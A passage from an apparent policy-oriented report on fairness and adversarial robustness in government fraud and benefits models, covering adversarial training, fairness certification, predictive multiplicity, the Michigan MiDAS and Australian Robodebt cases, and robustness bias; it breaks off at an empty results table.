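Training a model to pass this audit is a form of adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to cause the largest error. In each round, the computer draws a batch of records. For each record x, it finds the version x′ that maximises loss(x′) − λd(x, x′)², keeping the true outcome the same. It raises λ, which sets the penalty for moving records, if the batch has moved further than the budget allows, and lowers λ if the batch has moved less. Finally, it adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the altered records.

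In the fraud model, suppose b describes the claimant's postcode and the search can change b without penalty. An honest claimant has a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, and the loss is her score, 0.45. With λ = 3, the search moves b to 1 but a only to 0.7, which raises her score to 0.72. For a fraudulent claimant with a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, a low score is the error, so the search changes his record to a = 0.8 and b = 0. A training step then subtracts a tenth of the altered honest record from the model's weights and adds a tenth of the altered fraudulent one. The weight on a rises from 0.6 to 0.61, and the weight on b falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Further rounds drive the postcode's influence towards zero.

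Yurochkin and colleagues tried the method on a model that rates words as positive or negative. An ordinary version of the model was 95% accurate but rated typically white American names well above typically African-American ones, with a gap of 7.01 on its internal scale. The method cut the gap to 0.30 and kept accuracy at 94%. A variant of the method that used the 94 test names themselves as sensitive directions cut the gap to 0.11. But on a pair of sentences about going for Italian or Mexican food, the variant left a gap of 1.11, compared with 0.23 for the original method. If a public body trains its model on the auditor's own list of names, the audit may therefore overstate the model's fairness.

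They also predicted whether people in US census data earned at least $50,000. Changing "husband" to "wife" altered the ordinary model's prediction for 15% of people, and the new model's for 7%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on high and low earners, was 82.9% for the ordinary model and 78.9% for the new one.

The same experiment tested adversarial debiasing, in which a second network learns to predict a person's group from the first network's output, and the first network learns to make those predictions fail. The name is misleading, because the "adversary" is only a training device and the technique does not protect against people who falsify claims. It more than halved one measure of the gap in true-positive rates between men and women, but changing "husband" to "wife" altered 19% of the debiased model's predictions, more than in the ordinary model.

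### What a certificate of individual fairness covers

Testing can find a pair of similar people who get different decisions, while a certificate proves that no such pair exists. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that proving this is closely connected to verifying robustness, and that methods capable of proof typically work only on models of limited size. Ordinary models also tend to fail these fairness checks. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, cite a study of 25 commonly used classifiers in which a verifier proved 19 unfair and none fair, and could not decide on the other six. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) reports an unfair pair in 15 of 17 networks, and one search took more than eleven hours.

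In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) repair a network after training. They pick 100 people and consider every version of each person with, for example, a different sex, race or age. They calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could take across those versions, and retrain the network to narrow these ranges. A solver then finds the smallest change to the last layer that puts each person's whole range of outputs on one side of the decision threshold.

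In a small example from the paper, a network has a protected input x₁ between 0 and 8 and another input x₂ between −1 and 1. Two units compute x₁ + 6x₂ and x₁ − 6x₂, replacing negative values with zero, and the output is 1 minus a tenth of their sum. Each unit can reach 14, which suggests a minimum output of −1.8. But the first reaches 14 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1, so they can't both do so at once, and the true minimum is −0.6. With a threshold of 0, the decision can still flip. A repair based on the −1.8 estimate would cut the two output weights from 0.1 to 0.036, although 0.0625 would be low enough. Ma and colleagues therefore track how the units depend on the inputs, which gives tighter ranges and smaller changes.

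The guarantee held for all 100 people in every test, but it covers only those 100. Across the full datasets, the share of people whose decision would change with a protected attribute fell from 10.6% to 0.43% on average, and accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points. Applied to DWP's 1.4 million advances a year, a rate of 0.43% would be about 6,000 people.

Zhang and Sun aim to cover every possible input. They begin with an untrained network whose weights are close to zero, and a verifier proves that it ignores the sensitive attribute. For US census data, the proof required dividing the possible inputs into 16,000 blocks and took 38 minutes. They then train the network while randomly swapping the sensitive attribute in the records, with a probability chosen so that the updates do not, on average, favour any group. In tests on six datasets, changing the attribute altered nobody's decision. Accuracy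 on the census data was almost unchanged, but on the COMPAS data it dropped from 72.5% to 67.8%. The proof is weaker than the word "certified" suggests. It shows only that each update preserves fairness on average and to a linear approximation, so small errors could in principle build up over a long training run.

An agency can also get this guarantee more simply by deleting the sensitive field from its data, since the model then cannot respond to that field and no proof is needed. The model may still discriminate by postcode. A certificate is more useful when it also covers changes to other fields. Ma and colleagues tested a version in which weekly working hours could differ by one as well, and again achieved full consistency for the 100 people.

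### Protecting the worst-off group

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model for the worst case among several possible populations, instead of for the average case. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, consider every population that mixes a fixed set of groups in different proportions. The worst mixture always consists entirely of the worst-served group, so the problem becomes

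min over models θ of max over groups g of E_g[loss(θ)].

If a model errs on 10% of one group and 30% of another, its overall error rate cannot exceed 30%, however the mix of applicants changes. Lowering the 30% therefore protects against a distribution shift and helps the group that fares worst. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) presents this objective as a robustness problem and *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) presents it as a fairness problem, but the two requirements are identical for a given set of groups.

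In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues connect this aim to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for maximising the welfare of the worst-off group. One of their examples amounts to choosing where to put an office on a road. Suppose 90% of residents live at one end and 10% live two kilometres away at the other. Putting the office next to the majority gives the lowest average journey, 0.2 kilometres, but leaves the minority with a two-kilometre journey. Putting it halfway gives everyone a one-kilometre journey, which helps the worst-off group but makes the average journey five times as long. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their approach inherits the standard objections to Rawls, including that it is extremely averse to risk.

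In its simplest form, worst-group training repeatedly finds the group with the highest loss and adjusts the model to reduce it. This can fail with large neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare. An ordinary network was right 94.8% of the time overall but only 41.1% of the time in its worst group. Worst-group training also gave 41.1% in the worst group. Both networks had fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce in any group, and the errors appeared only on new photographs. When the researchers penalised large weights to prevent such a close fit, worst-group training reached 86.7% in the worst group, against 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. A low loss for every group in the training data therefore does not guarantee that a model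 will be accurate for every group of next year's claimants.

Many agencies do not record ethnicity or disability. Hashimoto and colleagues assume only that every group makes up at least some minimum share of the population. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) explains that any such group's average loss cannot exceed the average of an equal number of the largest losses overall. If the two largest losses among ten claims are 0.9 and 0.7, no group of two or more claims can have an average loss above 0.8. Hashimoto and colleagues' method sets a cut-off, ignores cases with losses below it, minimises the squared amounts by which the other losses exceed it, and searches for the best cut-off.

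But the people with the largest losses may have nothing in common. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the group it protects may not be one that has suffered discrimination. They also warn that an attacker's fake records can look just like those of a poorly served minority. This method gives such outliers extra weight, whereas classical robust statistics would discard them. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can protect unknown minorities and resist false data at the same time.

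### Where the two requirements part

A fairness distance reflects which differences between people should matter, while a threat model reflects which differences an attacker can produce. If an agency flags benefit claims using only declared savings, its rule passes a fairness test that changes the claimant's postcode, but anyone can hide savings. If it uses only postcodes from an official register, lying has no effect, but the rule fails the same test. A sensible fairness distance also places two people a pound either side of a legal savings limit far apart, but they are close together under a threat model that lets people misreport their savings slightly.

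A system that makes the same decision for everyone is trivially robust. It also satisfies the Lipschitz condition for any d and selects every group at the same rate. Dwork and colleagues avoid this useless solution by minimising the agency's losses subject to the condition, and Yurochkin and colleagues avoid it by measuring errors against the true outcome. A fairness proof can mean little without a test of accuracy. Zhang and Sun's untrained census network was provably fair and 75.4% accurate, but a model that predicted a low income for everybody would be about as accurate, since only a quarter of people in the data earn $50,000 or more.

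A rule can also treat similar people alike and still disadvantage a whole group. The Earthmover distance between two groups is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that members of one group would have to move for the two groups to look the same. Dwork and colleagues proved that, if d never exceeds 1, this equals the largest gap in selection rates that an individually fair rule can produce between the groups. When the groups have the same mix of relevant characteristics, the distance is zero and individual fairness guarantees demographic parity, but a large distance allows a large gap.

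In their loan example, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of the majority. The distance between people with similar scores is small, and the distance between high and low scorers is as large as possible. A lender can offer good terms to all the high scorers and poor terms to all the low scorers without violating individual fairness. 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority then get good terms. A hostile lender could even send low scorers an insulting advertisement, driving away most of the minority but few of the majority.

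Demographic parity does not guarantee individual fairness either, and even a good-faith attempt at parity can conflict with consistency. Benítez-Peña and colleagues give the example of separate thresholds for two groups, which equalise acceptance rates but give different decisions to similar people from different groups. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) reconciles parity and consistency by applying the Lipschitz condition within each group and letting the rule differ between groups. This works because it drops the requirement to treat similar people from different groups similarly.

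Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise: match each member of the minority to members of the majority, keeping the total distance as small as possible, and treat her as they would be treated. Selection rates are then equal across the two groups, and similar people within each group still get similar decisions. Another option is to change the distance d. A credit score or exam result may understate the ability of people who had fewer opportunities, in which case the strongest minority candidates should count as similar to the strongest majority candidates, whatever their raw scores. With d revised in this way, individual fairness would imply demographic parity.

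## Is an unreliable decision an unfair one?

Individual fairness compares how one model treats two similar people. A claimant can also ask whether another equally accurate model would have decided her case differently. For many people it would have, even when nobody has attacked the system.

### The same person under equally good models

A trained model depends on which past cases were in its data and on random choices during training. Training again on a different sample, or with another random seed, may produce a model that is just as accurate but wrong about different people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Suppose two fraud models each make 50 mistakes on the same 1,000 claims. They can disagree about up to 100 claims, if none of their mistakes overlap, and the outcome of each disputed claim then depends on which model the agency installed.

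Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this disagreement on datasets that fairness researchers often use. They set aside part of each dataset for testing, drew 101 random samples from the rest and trained one model on each sample. They then compared the 101 decisions about every test case, and repeated the exercise for ten different divisions of the data. If B₁ of the B models decide a case one way and B₀ decide it the other way, the case's self-consistency is

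1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1)).

This is the probability that two of the models, picked at random, agree. It is 1 when the models are unanimous and about 0.5 when they split evenly.

On the COMPAS data, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, the models split almost evenly, so choosing a model was like tossing a coin. The usual group criteria did not reveal this, because the average gaps in error rates between racial groups were fairly small and the models were equally inconsistent about both groups. On older US census data, however, predictions of men's incomes were less consistent than predictions of women's.

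Cooper and colleagues propose taking a majority vote, but only when self-consistency is at least 0.75, meaning that at most 14 of 101 models disagree with the majority. Otherwise the system abstains and leaves the case to another process, such as review by an official. On the census data, this cut the error rate from 17% for single models to 8% on the cases the system still decided. On the cases where it abstained, the error rate would have been close to 40%. But almost half of the COMPAS cases would have fallen below the cut-off and led to abstention. Averaging groups of models before the vote reduces abstentions but raises the census error rate to 14%.

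A more controversial result of the same experiments is that averaging over many models nearly eliminated most of the gaps between groups on the standard datasets, without any fairness method. Cooper and colleagues conclude that much published evidence of unfairness reflects chance variation in a few training runs. This is a serious criticism of research that trains new models on the COMPAS data, but it does not apply to ProPublica's findings about the commercial COMPAS score, because ProPublica examined the scores that defendants actually received. Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the models share, such as one they learned from biased arrest records.

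Multiplicity can be milder in practice. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. They built 78 alternative scoring models of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of these people, and two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time, although the models weighted the same facts very differently. By their formula, if 78 models were each wrong about 30% of people and their mistakes were spread out evenly, two models picked at random could agree as little as 57% of the time. The RisCanvi models mostly made mistakes about the same people, and their disagreements were concentrated close to the threshold.

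The two studies are not directly comparable. Singh and Castillo trained all their models on the same records. They allowed only models that had similar gaps between groups and could not raise a person's score for making progress in rehabilitation. Cooper and colleagues varied the training data and imposed no such rules, which left more room for disagreement between models.

*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research showing that group fairness requirements can make decisions about individuals more arbitrary, and that the people affected tend to see this as unfair. Much less is known about whether arbitrary scores lead to arbitrary outcomes when an official makes the final decision. An agency could test this by copying the design of *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions in which reviewers saw scores from one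 of two equally accurate models, chosen at random.

### When arbitrariness wrongs someone

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision does not in itself wrong anyone. Suppose a lender turns down a good borrower because its model has learned a meaningless pattern. The borrower can complain that a better model would have accepted her, but that amounts to saying the lender should pursue its profits more efficiently, which it does not owe her. If the lender rejected her because of her race, it would wrong her, but the wrong would be the discrimination rather than the arbitrariness.

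Creel and Hellman think an unreliable decision can become unfair when many lenders or employers use the same model, or models trained on the same data, because a borrower or job applicant then faces the same mistake everywhere. They argue that excluding someone from a whole area of life needs a justification, and a meaningless pattern is not one. They therefore want to make decisions less uniform, for example by picking at random from several good models for each decision.

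Their argument concerns decisions for which nobody has laid down specific criteria, but many public decisions do have such criteria. If the law entitles a claimant to a benefit, an agency that refuses it has denied her something she is owed, however rare the mistake. There is also usually only one benefits agency, so a claimant whom its model misjudges cannot apply elsewhere. The case for tolerating isolated arbitrary decisions is therefore much weaker in government than in business.

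Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that fairness sometimes requires a lottery, even though a lottery seems more arbitrary than a flawed model. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is something a person is owed for reasons of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either without a draw ignores the other's claim. Broome adds that if equal claims deserve equal chances, a slightly weaker claim should not reduce a person's chance to zero, so he proposes weighting the lottery by the strength of each claim. If three jobseekers with claims of strength 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 were competing for one training place, their chances would be 40%, 33% and 27%.

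Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery would sometimes give the prize to someone with a very weak claim rather than someone with an overwhelming one. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, in which the strongest claims succeed automatically and only those near the cut-off enter the draw. They tested it on Swiss records of unemployed people, with places for a quarter of them and the aim of reaching those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% went to people in that target group. Allocating half the places by a lottery among people near the cut-off lowered that figure by only 0.8 percentage points, because the predictions were too uncertain for strict ranking to gain much.

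Lotteries also spread rejections more evenly. Suppose the same equally deserving people apply to four schemes, each with places for a quarter of them. If all four schemes use the same ranking, 75% of applicants get nothing. If each scheme holds its own lottery, that share falls to 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

Jain and colleagues would not use lotteries in criminal justice, where each defendant is entitled to a judgement on the facts of her own case. The same reasoning applies to benefit fraud. An agency can fairly choose at random whom to check, since it cannot check everyone and has to check someone, but it cannot fairly decide at random who committed fraud.

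Singh and Castillo suggest giving people the benefit of the doubt in decisions that punish, by assigning each inmate the lowest score from the 78 models. In their test, this wrongly labelled 28% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for single models built for accuracy alone. It also missed 31% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17%. The rule therefore shifts the burden of uncertainty from inmates to the public, and whether to do that is a policy choice that better statistics cannot settle.

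### Two systems that were consistently wrong

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using fraud-detection software called MiDAS in October 2013. According to the appeal court ruling in *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity*, the software searched for discrepancies in people's records. A discrepancy is a reasonable basis for asking a question, but the agency let the software classify it as fraud and impose the penalty.

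In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court described two former claimants whose money the agency wrongly took and later returned. In December 2014, nine months after Grant Bauserman's benefits ended, the agency accused him of misleading it and demanded $19,910. He appealed on time through the agency's website, but the agency still seized his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been eligible all along and had hidden nothing. The agency also demanded more than $8,000 from Teddy Broe, who missed the deadline to appeal because it sent its messages to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. It later withdrew its finding against him too.

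The agency stopped these automatic findings in August 2015 and required trained staff to review every potential fraud case. In 2017 its staff were re-examining about 50,000 cases affecting about 40,000 residents, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agreement also covered wage records, which must let the agency match earnings to a particular week. Otherwise, honest claimants who worked for only part of a period can appear to have been paid while claiming.

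Compensation reached far fewer people. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional right to due process, and the State of Michigan (2022) then announced a $20 million settlement. An earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. A court approved the settlement in January 2024, and it covered about 3,000 people, as Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

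Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, also mishandled the timing of earnings. Benefit recipients had to declare their income every two weeks. The government compared these declarations with annual income figures from the tax office, divided evenly across the year. If the average was higher than the declared amount, the government treated the person as owing money unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

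Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no earnings. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the calculation makes it look as if she hid A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. Someone with a steady part-time wage would not have had this problem. The mistake affected people with irregular work, including students and casual workers, who often need benefits for part of a year.

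In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid a settlement of A$112 million. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

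Robodebt produced wrong debts without machine learning, and it had no predictive multiplicity. Given the same figures, it would have produced the same wrong debt every time. Self-consistency measures whether models agree, so models can score perfectly and still be wrong about everyone. In both countries, the remedy for the individual was to have someone look at the evidence before the state took her money.

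### Fairness measured at launch

An agency may test a model carefully before using it and still find later that it treats groups differently. One reason is errors in the data. In *How Robust is your Fair Model?*, Small, Shao and colleagues (2022) added random noise of increasing strength to five datasets and compared three ways of making a model fairer. The first removes correlations with the protected group from the data before training. The second balances accuracy against fairness during training. The third sets different thresholds for different groups after training, without changing the model.

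Adjusting the thresholds mostly worked best when there was little noise, but it was the method most sensitive to noise and often did worst when there was a lot. The other two methods became fairer as the noise increased. However, heavy noise makes all groups look alike, so a model has less to discriminate on but also less to predict with. Small and colleagues treat growing fairness under noise as the mark of a robust method, but a useless model could meet that standard. Their results are better evidence that an agency using separate thresholds should check those thresholds whenever the quality of its data changes. Small and colleagues also note that people sometimes misreport their own group for fear of discrimination, which would affect these thresholds directly.

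Fairness measurements can also vary with who happens to be in the sample. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) describes an experiment that drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 records each from a credit dataset, trained a model on each sample and compared the measured unfairness with the true figure for the full dataset. It also calculated the worst unfairness possible if the population differed slightly from the sample. This worst-case figure was usually higher than the true one, so an auditor could use it as a cautious estimate.

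Some changes in the population affect one fairness criterion and leave another intact. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider what happens when the base rate changes within a group but fraudulent claims, and honest ones, still look the same as before. The true-positive and false-positive rates then stay the same, so a model that satisfied equalized odds will continue to do so. If π is the group's base rate, the share of claims flagged is

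π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

and this changes with π. So does the share of flags that are right.

In the earlier example, the model flagged 12% of claims in group A and 6% in group B, and half of the flags in each group were correct. Suppose a recession doubles group B's fraud rate to 10%. The model still finds 60% of fraudulent claims and flags 3.2% of honest ones, so it now flags 8.8% of the group's claims, and 68% of those flags are correct. Predictive parity no longer holds, although the model itself hasn't changed. Asiaee and Aryan prove that demographic parity is just as fragile. If a model predicts better than chance in each group, demographic parity survives such a change only if the groups' base rates move in exactly the right proportion.

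Real populations change in messier ways. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (*Emerging algorithmic bias*, 2025) studied 1.74 million operations on US veterans between 2013 and 2023. They trained models on the 2013 cases to predict death, hospital readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then checked the results by race and sex every three months for ten years. They also tested versions that updated automatically when accuracy fell for the patient population as a whole. The update process recalibrated the readmission model six times.

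The gaps between groups shifted over time in both the original and the updated models. Updating sometimes closed a gap and sometimes widened it, even when the gap had been stable. Women accounted for only 7.6% of the operations in 2013, so an update could improve the overall figures while doing little for them. The estimates for women were also imprecise. On this evidence, DWP should repeat its fairness assessment whenever it retrains its advances model, rather than assume that retraining has removed any disparity.

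### Which safeguards also work against an attacker

Checking facts against an independent source helps with both accidents and attacks. Weekly wage records from employers would protect an honest claimant from a false average and expose someone who hid a job. Checking only whether a figure is plausible is weaker, because it will catch a slip such as an extra zero but not a lie that uses a believable number.

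Monitoring can reveal a large attack, such as hundreds of similar claims in one week. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, and mention a proposal to make agencies seek approval for their systems again at regular intervals. They note that models used for enforcement need constant updating because some people adapt to avoid detection. This adaptation also violates the assumption behind Asiaee and Aryan's reassuring result, because fraudulent claims no longer look as they did. If only some groups learn how to avoid detection, the model will find fraud at different rates in different groups. However, a careful attacker may leave little trace in the totals. Fifty false requests among the 1.4 million advances DWP pays in a year would not visibly change any average.

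Sending uncertain cases to an official works against an attacker who can change a score only slightly. In the invented fraud model from earlier, claims that score 0.5 or more go to a caseworker, and an applicant can lower her score by at most 0.09. If the agency also reviews every claim between 0.41 and 0.5, no such applicant can escape review by altering her data, but the agency will check more honest people. An organised group that can invent a whole household is not bound by that limit. It can submit a claim that looks ordinary, and all 101 of Cooper and colleagues' models might classify it as honest.

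Some safeguards for honest people make an attack easier. If an agency clears anyone whom at least one of 78 models considers low-risk, a fraudster has to fool only the most lenient model. Picking a model at random for each request has a similar weakness when people can ask again. If one model in ten would pass a false claim, a fraudster who makes ten requests has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. The agency can prevent this by picking one model at random for each person and using it for all of that person's requests.

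Testing on ordinary cases offers the least protection, because a gang that discovers a fault too rare to affect the error rate can exploit it in every claim it submits.

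## Does hardening a model against altered inputs make it less fair?

An agency that expects people to alter their data can prepare its model through adversarial training. This standard method trains the model on records altered to cause the largest error. Whether it makes the model less fair depends on the groups compared, the fairness criterion used and what an attacker can change.

### One round of adversarial training

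Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the task as a maximisation inside a minimisation:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part is the worst-case loss that Carlini and colleagues use to measure robustness, where L is the loss and S is the set of permitted changes δ. Training adds the outer part, a search for model weights θ that keep this loss small.

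Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to solve the inner problem. It repeats the step

x_new = Π( x + α × sign of the gradient of L ).

The gradient shows, for each feature, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attack moves every feature by α in that direction. If this takes the record outside the budget ε, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest permitted point.

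In the invented fraud model, score = 0.6a + 0.3b and the threshold is 0.5. A fraudulent claim with a = 0.7 and b = 0.4 scores 0.54. Its loss is 1 minus its score, so the attack lowers both features. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, the first step gives a = 0.66 and b = 0.36, and the score falls to 0.504. The second step gives 0.62 and 0.32, and the score falls to 0.468, which is below the threshold, so the model no longer flags the claim. A third step would give 0.58 and 0.28, but these are more than ε from the original values, so the projection returns the features to 0.6 and 0.3, where the claim scores 0.45. An honest claim with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3 has a loss equal to its score, so the attack raises its features to 0.6 and 0.4.

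The computer then updates the weights. If it adds a tenth of the altered fraudulent record and subtracts a tenth of the altered honest one, the weight on a stays at 0.60 and the weight on b falls to 0.29. Training on the unaltered records would have raised them to 0.62 and 0.31. The attack moved each record towards the other by 0.1 in both features, which erased the difference in a and reversed the difference in b, so neither feature indicates fraud any longer. The next round attacks the updated model.

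The gradient of this simple model never changes direction, so a single step of 0.1 would have found the same worst case. In a neural network the direction changes, so the attack needs several steps and may still miss the worst case. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and reached very similar losses every time. They took this as evidence that PGD finds about the worst that any attack using gradients can do. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their hardened networks were more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits but only 46% on small colour photographs.

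### Groups that crowd the threshold

Two groups can have identical error rates and still differ in how easily a small change flips their decisions. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this robustness bias. For a group G and a distance τ, they measure it as

| P(d(x) > τ, given that x is in G) − P(d(x) > τ, given that x is not in G) |,

where d(x) is the distance from a record to the nearest point at which its decision changes, and only correctly classified records count. In their illustration, a model classifies everybody correctly, yet an attacker with a fixed budget can flip 70% of one group and 30% of the other. A different boundary through the same data is just as accurate and exposes 30% of each.

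Suppose younger and older claimants each submit 1,000 claims to the invented fraud model, and 100 in each group are fraudulent. The model flags every fraudulent claim and no honest one, so it meets equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity. A claimant who can alter each feature by 0.1 can move her score by 0.09.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims less than 0.09 above the threshold | 40 | 10 |
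| Honest claims less than 0.09 below the threshold | 90 | 18 |
| Share of frauds caught if every fraudster alters the data | 60% | 90% |
| Share of honest claims flagged if every error goes the wrong way | 10% | 2% |

With τ = 0.1, 87% of younger and 97.2% of older claimants have secure decisions, a robustness bias of about ten percentage points. This figure combines younger fraudsters, who gain from being close to the threshold, with honest younger claimants, who risk a needless check because of a typing error. An agency should therefore measure the two sides of the threshold separately.

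Nanda and colleagues also looked for robustness bias in networks that guess a person's age bracket from a photograph, a task they consider flawed. In all the networks they tested on one collection of faces, small changes to the photograph tended to flip the predicted bracket more easily for Black people and less easily for Asian people. The size of the difference varied a good deal between networks, so the cause lies partly in the data and partly in the model.

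The measurements are also uncertain, because nobody can calculate d(x) exactly for a large network and an auditor has to estimate it. One method uses the size of the smallest successful attack, and another uses a radius within which the decision probably holds. Nanda and colleagues compared both estimates with exact distances in a simple model. The attack-based estimates matched the exact distances on which group was more exposed in 125 of 151 comparisons. The radius-based estimates matched in only 101, and guessing would have matched in about half.

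### Output classes and protected groups

Much of the research on "robust fairness" compares the categories a model predicts, such as cats and cars, rather than groups of people. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which gave the problem its name, used a standard set of photographs with ten categories. An ordinary network misclassified 11.3% of cats and 1.8% of cars. After adversarial training, it misclassified 34.8% of cats and 6.1% of cars. Under attack, the ordinary network misclassified every image, while the hardened one misclassified 82.7% of cats and 34.3% of cars. Hardening thus protected cars much better than cats, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered images more for cats.

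Xu and colleagues proved that hardening makes a model less fair in a simple case where one class is more spread out than the other. Suppose, in one dimension, that honest claims have suspicion scores that average −2 with a standard deviation of 1, while fraudulent claims average 2 with a standard deviation of 2. If the two kinds are equally common, the threshold with the fewest errors is −0.34. It flags 4.8% of honest claims and misses 12.1% of fraudulent ones. Now suppose an attacker can move any score by 1 toward the other class. The best threshold must then treat honest claims as averaging −1 and fraudulent ones as averaging 1, which raises it to 0.24. On unaltered claims, this threshold flags only 1.3% of honest ones but misses 18.9% of fraudulent ones, so errors fall for the class that was already easier to classify and rise for the harder one.

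The result in this example also depends on the threat model. Honest claimants have no reason to make themselves look suspicious. If only fraudsters alter their data, the best threshold moves the other way, to −0.58, and flags 7.8% of honest claims instead of 4.8%.

In a fraud model, the two classes are "fraudulent" and "honest", so a gap between classes is a gap between the rate of missed frauds and the rate of false alarms. It doesn't measure any difference between men and women. If both sexes have the same error rates before hardening and their scores have the same distributions within each class, moving the threshold changes the rates equally for both, and equalized odds still holds. Xu and colleagues suggest that a hardened face-recognition system might protect ethnic communities unequally. That may well be true, but their results compare classes of objects, such as cats and cars, and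 so are not evidence for it. *To be Robust and to be Fair*, a 2023 study, comb

ines adversarial training with fairness methods on census and COMPAS data and reports results separately for Black and white people.

Later methods try to narrow the gap between classes during training. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several that give difficult classes more weight or attack each class with a different strength. *FERD* (2025) says that improving overall robustness "inevitably" produces large differences between classes. The theorem does not support "inevitably", since the effect disappears when both classes are equally spread out.

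*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) measures the gap in finished models without attacking them. It scores each image by subtracting the network's confidence in the strongest rival class from its confidence in the right class, then multiplying by about 1.25. If the network is wrong, the score is zero. The score is a certified minimum for how far an attacker must alter the image to change the answer, and each class's score is the average over its images. Among 17 hardened networks tested on the ten-category photographs, cats had the lowest score in 13 and cars the highest in 10.

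Shah and colleagues report that more robust networks have wider gaps between their best and worst classes, and they interpret this as a tension between robustness and fairness. Their figures allow a more favourable reading. One weak network has an average score of 0.105 and a gap of 0.111, while the strongest has an average of 0.526 and a gap of 0.319. But the strongest network's worst class scores 0.335, more than twice the score of the weak network's best class, so someone who cares about the worst-off class would choose the strongest network despite its wider gap. Its relative inequality, measured by a version of the Gini coefficient, is also lower.

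The same averaging would work for protected groups, but the scores would be less accurate for small groups. With 1,000 images in each of ten classes, the scores are accurate to within 0.07 with 95% confidence. By the same method, the scores of two groups of 100 people each would be accurate only to within 0.19, and the gap between them only to within 0.37, which is larger than many of the differences an auditor would look for.

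### An experiment with men and women

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested how hardening affects protected groups. Using 45,222 records from the Adult Income data, taken from a US census survey, they trained logistic regression and a small neural network with 64 hidden units to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The models did not receive the person's sex. The researchers used it only to compare results and, in some versions, to control the gap between men and women during training. They repeated everything three times, with a new data split and new random choices each time.

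The attack could change six numbers: age, years of education, weekly hours, capital gains, capital losses and the survey's statistical weight for each record. At full strength it could move each by 0.3 standard deviations, which is about four years of age or three and a half hours of work a week. It did not change categories such as occupation and marital status.

Rivas and Frank compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a "parity budget", which limits the difference between men's and women's average scores. In the table, the parity gap is the share of men predicted to earn more than $50,000 minus the share of women. The last column is the men's true-positive rate minus the women's. All figures are averages over the three runs, and gaps are in percentage points.

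| | Balanced accuracy, unaltered data | Balanced accuracy, strongest attack | Parity gap, unaltered data | Parity gap, strongest attack | True-positive gap, unaltered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
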